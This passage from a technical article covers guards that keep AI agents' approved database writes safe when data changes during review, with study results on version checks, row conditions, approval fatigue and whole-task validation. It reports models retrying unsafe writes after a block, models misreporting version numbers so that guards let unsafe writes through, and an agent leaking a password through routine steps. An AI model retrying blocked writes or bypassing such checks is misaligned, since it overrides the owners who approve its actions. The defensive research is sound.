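|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 100% | 0% | 0.22 ms |
| Separate check before the write | 100% | 0% | 0.30 ms |
| Global counter | 0% | 100% | 0.13 ms |
| Version recorded by the runtime | 0% | 80% | 0.10 ms |
| Condition on the row | 0% | 0% | 0.19 ms |
| Serializable transaction | 0% | 0% | 0.68 ms |
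| Row lock before the check | 0% | 0% | 0.52 ms |

Unguarded writes and writes made after a separate check were both unsafe in every run with a harmful change, or 45.5 percent of all 3,520 runs. That is the worst case for writes made after a separate check. When the other sessions made their changes at random times, these writes were unsafe in at most 0.2 percent of attempts, because the gap between check and write lasts less than a millisecond. Unguarded writes were still unsafe in up to 66 percent of attempts. Rechecking just before the write therefore removes most of the risk from a long review, and moving the check into the write removes the rest with almost no overhead.

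The block rates follow largely from the test's design. Four fifths of the harmless changes updated the row, so a version check had to block 80 percent of them. A real shop may have a very different mix of changes. In the random-timing test with sixteen busy writers, the version check unnecessarily blocked between 4.8 and 45.5 percent of attempts, depending on how many of the changes were harmless.

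### Version numbers from the model

Less predictably, the guard's safety depended on where the version number came from. Zheng and colleagues collected 3,456 proposed actions from three small language models, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B, and replayed each one unchanged under every guard. Each proposal included the model's own record of the version it had read. The guard let unsafe writes through in 4.9 percent of decisions when it relied on that number, but none when it used the number the software had recorded while serving the read.

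Suppose the row is at version 17, but the model gives 18 in its proposal. If a harmful change then moves the row to version 18, the numbers match and the write goes ahead. Phi-4-mini gave a version other than the one shown in 43.7 percent of its proposals and accounted for most of the unsafe writes. The larger Gemma4-31B was unsafe in only 0.1 percent of decisions and Qwen3.5-27B in 1.1 percent, so a current frontier model would probably copy the number reliably. But there is no reason to rely on that. The preview tool should keep the version, count or digest on its own side, as *sw-postgres-mcp* does with its digests, and never accept one from the agent.

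### Hazards outside the condition

The condition on the row looks ideal in the main test, but that test contained only dangers that the condition was written to cover. ShiftGuard also includes five that it wasn't, with 20 trials each:

| Danger that arises after the agent's read | Condition on the row | Version check |
|---|---|---|
| The approval for a new role expires | Lets the write through | Blocks it |
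| Someone promotes a newer snapshot | Lets the write through | Blocks it |
| Another change of the same credential begins | Lets the write through | Blocks it |
| A new job starts using the file to be deleted | Lets the write through | Lets the write through |
| The quota for more workers runs out | Lets the write through | Lets the write through |

All five got past the condition in every trial. The version check stopped the three that changed the row itself. The main argument for version checks and digests, despite their false alarms, is that they can stop a change that nobody thought of when writing the condition.

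Nothing stopped the last two, because the change was in another table. Zheng and colleagues tried to fix one by adding a subquery that looks for jobs using the file. This worked when the other session had committed before the deletion began. When the two overlapped, the deletion went wrong in all 100 trials, because the subquery read a snapshot from before the other session's commit. There were no failures when both sessions locked the file's row first and the check ran afterwards in a new statement. The median time rose from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. The shop's `holds` table needs a lock for the same reason.

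Checking a different system before writing to the database leaves a similar gap. When the software asked a separate authorization service for permission and then wrote to the database, 9.1 percent of all forced runs were unsafe because someone revoked the permission between the check and the write. The shop would have the same problem if it asked a payment company about open refunds before deleting the orders.

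The study is limited because most of its models are small, its harmful changes come from scripts, and the same researchers wrote the guards and the program that judged the results. Its use of single-row operations is the most important limit for previews, since a bulk deletion gives a strict check far more chances to fail. If each of the 13,200 orders has a one in 10,000 chance of a harmless change during the review, and the changes are independent, the chance that at least one order changes is about 73 percent, so a guard that rejects the whole deletion for one changed row would usually reject it.

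### What strict and loose guards mean for approvals

When a replay is refused, the owner has to approve the deletion again. At 40 cancellations an hour, the shop gets one every 90 seconds on average. If the cancellations arrive at random and the owner takes five minutes, there is about a 96 percent chance that an exact digest will reject her approval. Even if she approves within the 60-second life of the default plan token, the chance is almost half. After the third request for the same deletion, she will probably stop reading the details, making the review worse than it would have been without the guard.

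A looser guard that accepts any count within one percent of the preview may delete 132 orders that nobody has seen. The shop doesn't have to choose between a strict guard and a loose one if the tool restates the approved keys, because new cancellations then neither block the deletion nor become part of it. The tool can then report that it deleted 13,200 orders and that 40 newer ones remain. If the owner wants to delete those too, she only has to review those 40.

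*Authority at Commit Time* (2026) proposes a compromise for statements that can't use a list of keys. The agent's proposal declares its dependencies, and the system commits it only if they are all still current. Changes to anything else don't block it. But the declaration can be incomplete in the same way as ShiftGuard's conditions, especially if the agent writes it.

Some approved operations also count toward the same limit. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the example of a team's spending budget. One operation goes to a human for review when the team has spent 9 credits, and a second operation commits before the human decides. The system has to check the budget again and deny the first operation even if the human approved it. A shop that allows agents to delete at most 10,000 rows a day would have this problem with two deletions of 6,600 orders each. Each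 deletion is within the limit when the owner reviews it, but together they exceed it. At each commit, the tool has to lock the row that holds the day's total and add the new deletions to it.

The wording of a refusal affects what the agent does next. Zheng and colleagues showed models 1,839 blocked writes that were no longer safe to make:

| What the model learned after the block | Tried the unsafe write again |
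|---|---|
| The version has changed, with data from a possibly outdated copy | 48.2% |
| The version has changed, with the current data | 26.6% |
| A condition has failed, with the current data | 5.2% |
| Which condition failed, with the value found | 1.6% |

The last improvement is smaller than the five points the researchers had set in advance as meaningful, but the overall drop is large. An error such as "order 17 is now paid, not cancelled" is therefore better than a bare `ROWSET_CHANGED`. The guard still has to block the second attempt because no wording eliminated retries.

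### Validating a whole task before it commits

Two research systems from 2026 check everything an agent does for a task, rather than a single statement. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an agent change files in a private copy of its workspace and holds back outgoing actions such as messages. When the task is finished, the system checks the changes and actions together against its rules. If they pass, it copies the files to the real workspace and releases the actions. Otherwise, it discards both.

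Checking the whole task can reveal problems that checking each step alone would miss. For example, an agent may leak a password through a series of routine steps, by reading a log that contains it, summarising the log and sending the summary to a chat channel. Cordon also applies the user's permissions and the system's policy as they stand at the commit, so a permission revoked during the task no longer counts.

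Chen and colleagues built 45 risky workflows to test this. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Adapters modelled on existing defences stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. The workflows cover five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address, so its perfect score is limited evidence of how it would handle other risks. ShiftGuard's condition also had a perfect record until it was applied to dangers outside its rules. In a separate test of 15 rollbacks, Cordon restored the files in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could continue its work each time. On two sets of ordinary tasks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it.

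None of these tests involved database rows or another user changing the data during the task, so they don't show how Cordon would handle the 40 new cancellations. Cordon does make a related check when it recovers from a crash during a commit. It finishes copying the files only if they still match a list it made beforehand, and otherwise rolls back.

Sun and colleagues validate more often, in every cycle of an agent's multi-step task, which they call an "agentic transaction". In each cycle, the agent explores the data, runs code and checks the result, and the cycle then either commits or runs again. A failed cycle leaves nothing in the workspace or in the agent's memory. The check looks for execution errors, has a language model review the work, and measures how much the evidence from the exploration supports the code. For that measurement, a small model calculates how probable the code is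 with and without the evidence. If the evidence hardly changes the probability, the agent may have guessed.

On 104 data-science tasks, this agent scored 74.6 percent, compared with 64.0 percent for Claude Code using the same language model. This agent took more than twice as many coding steps as Claude Code. In one group of tasks, letting failed cycles affect later ones lowered the score from 90.0 to 78.3 percent.

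These tasks involve analysing files that nobody else is changing, so the results don't measure the effect of drift. The check might detect that an agent has misunderstood what "cancelled" means in the shop's data, which a digest can't. But code that the evidence supported an hour ago can still delete 40 orders too many if the rows have since changed, so a tool that validates the agent's reasoning also needs a guard against changes to the rows.
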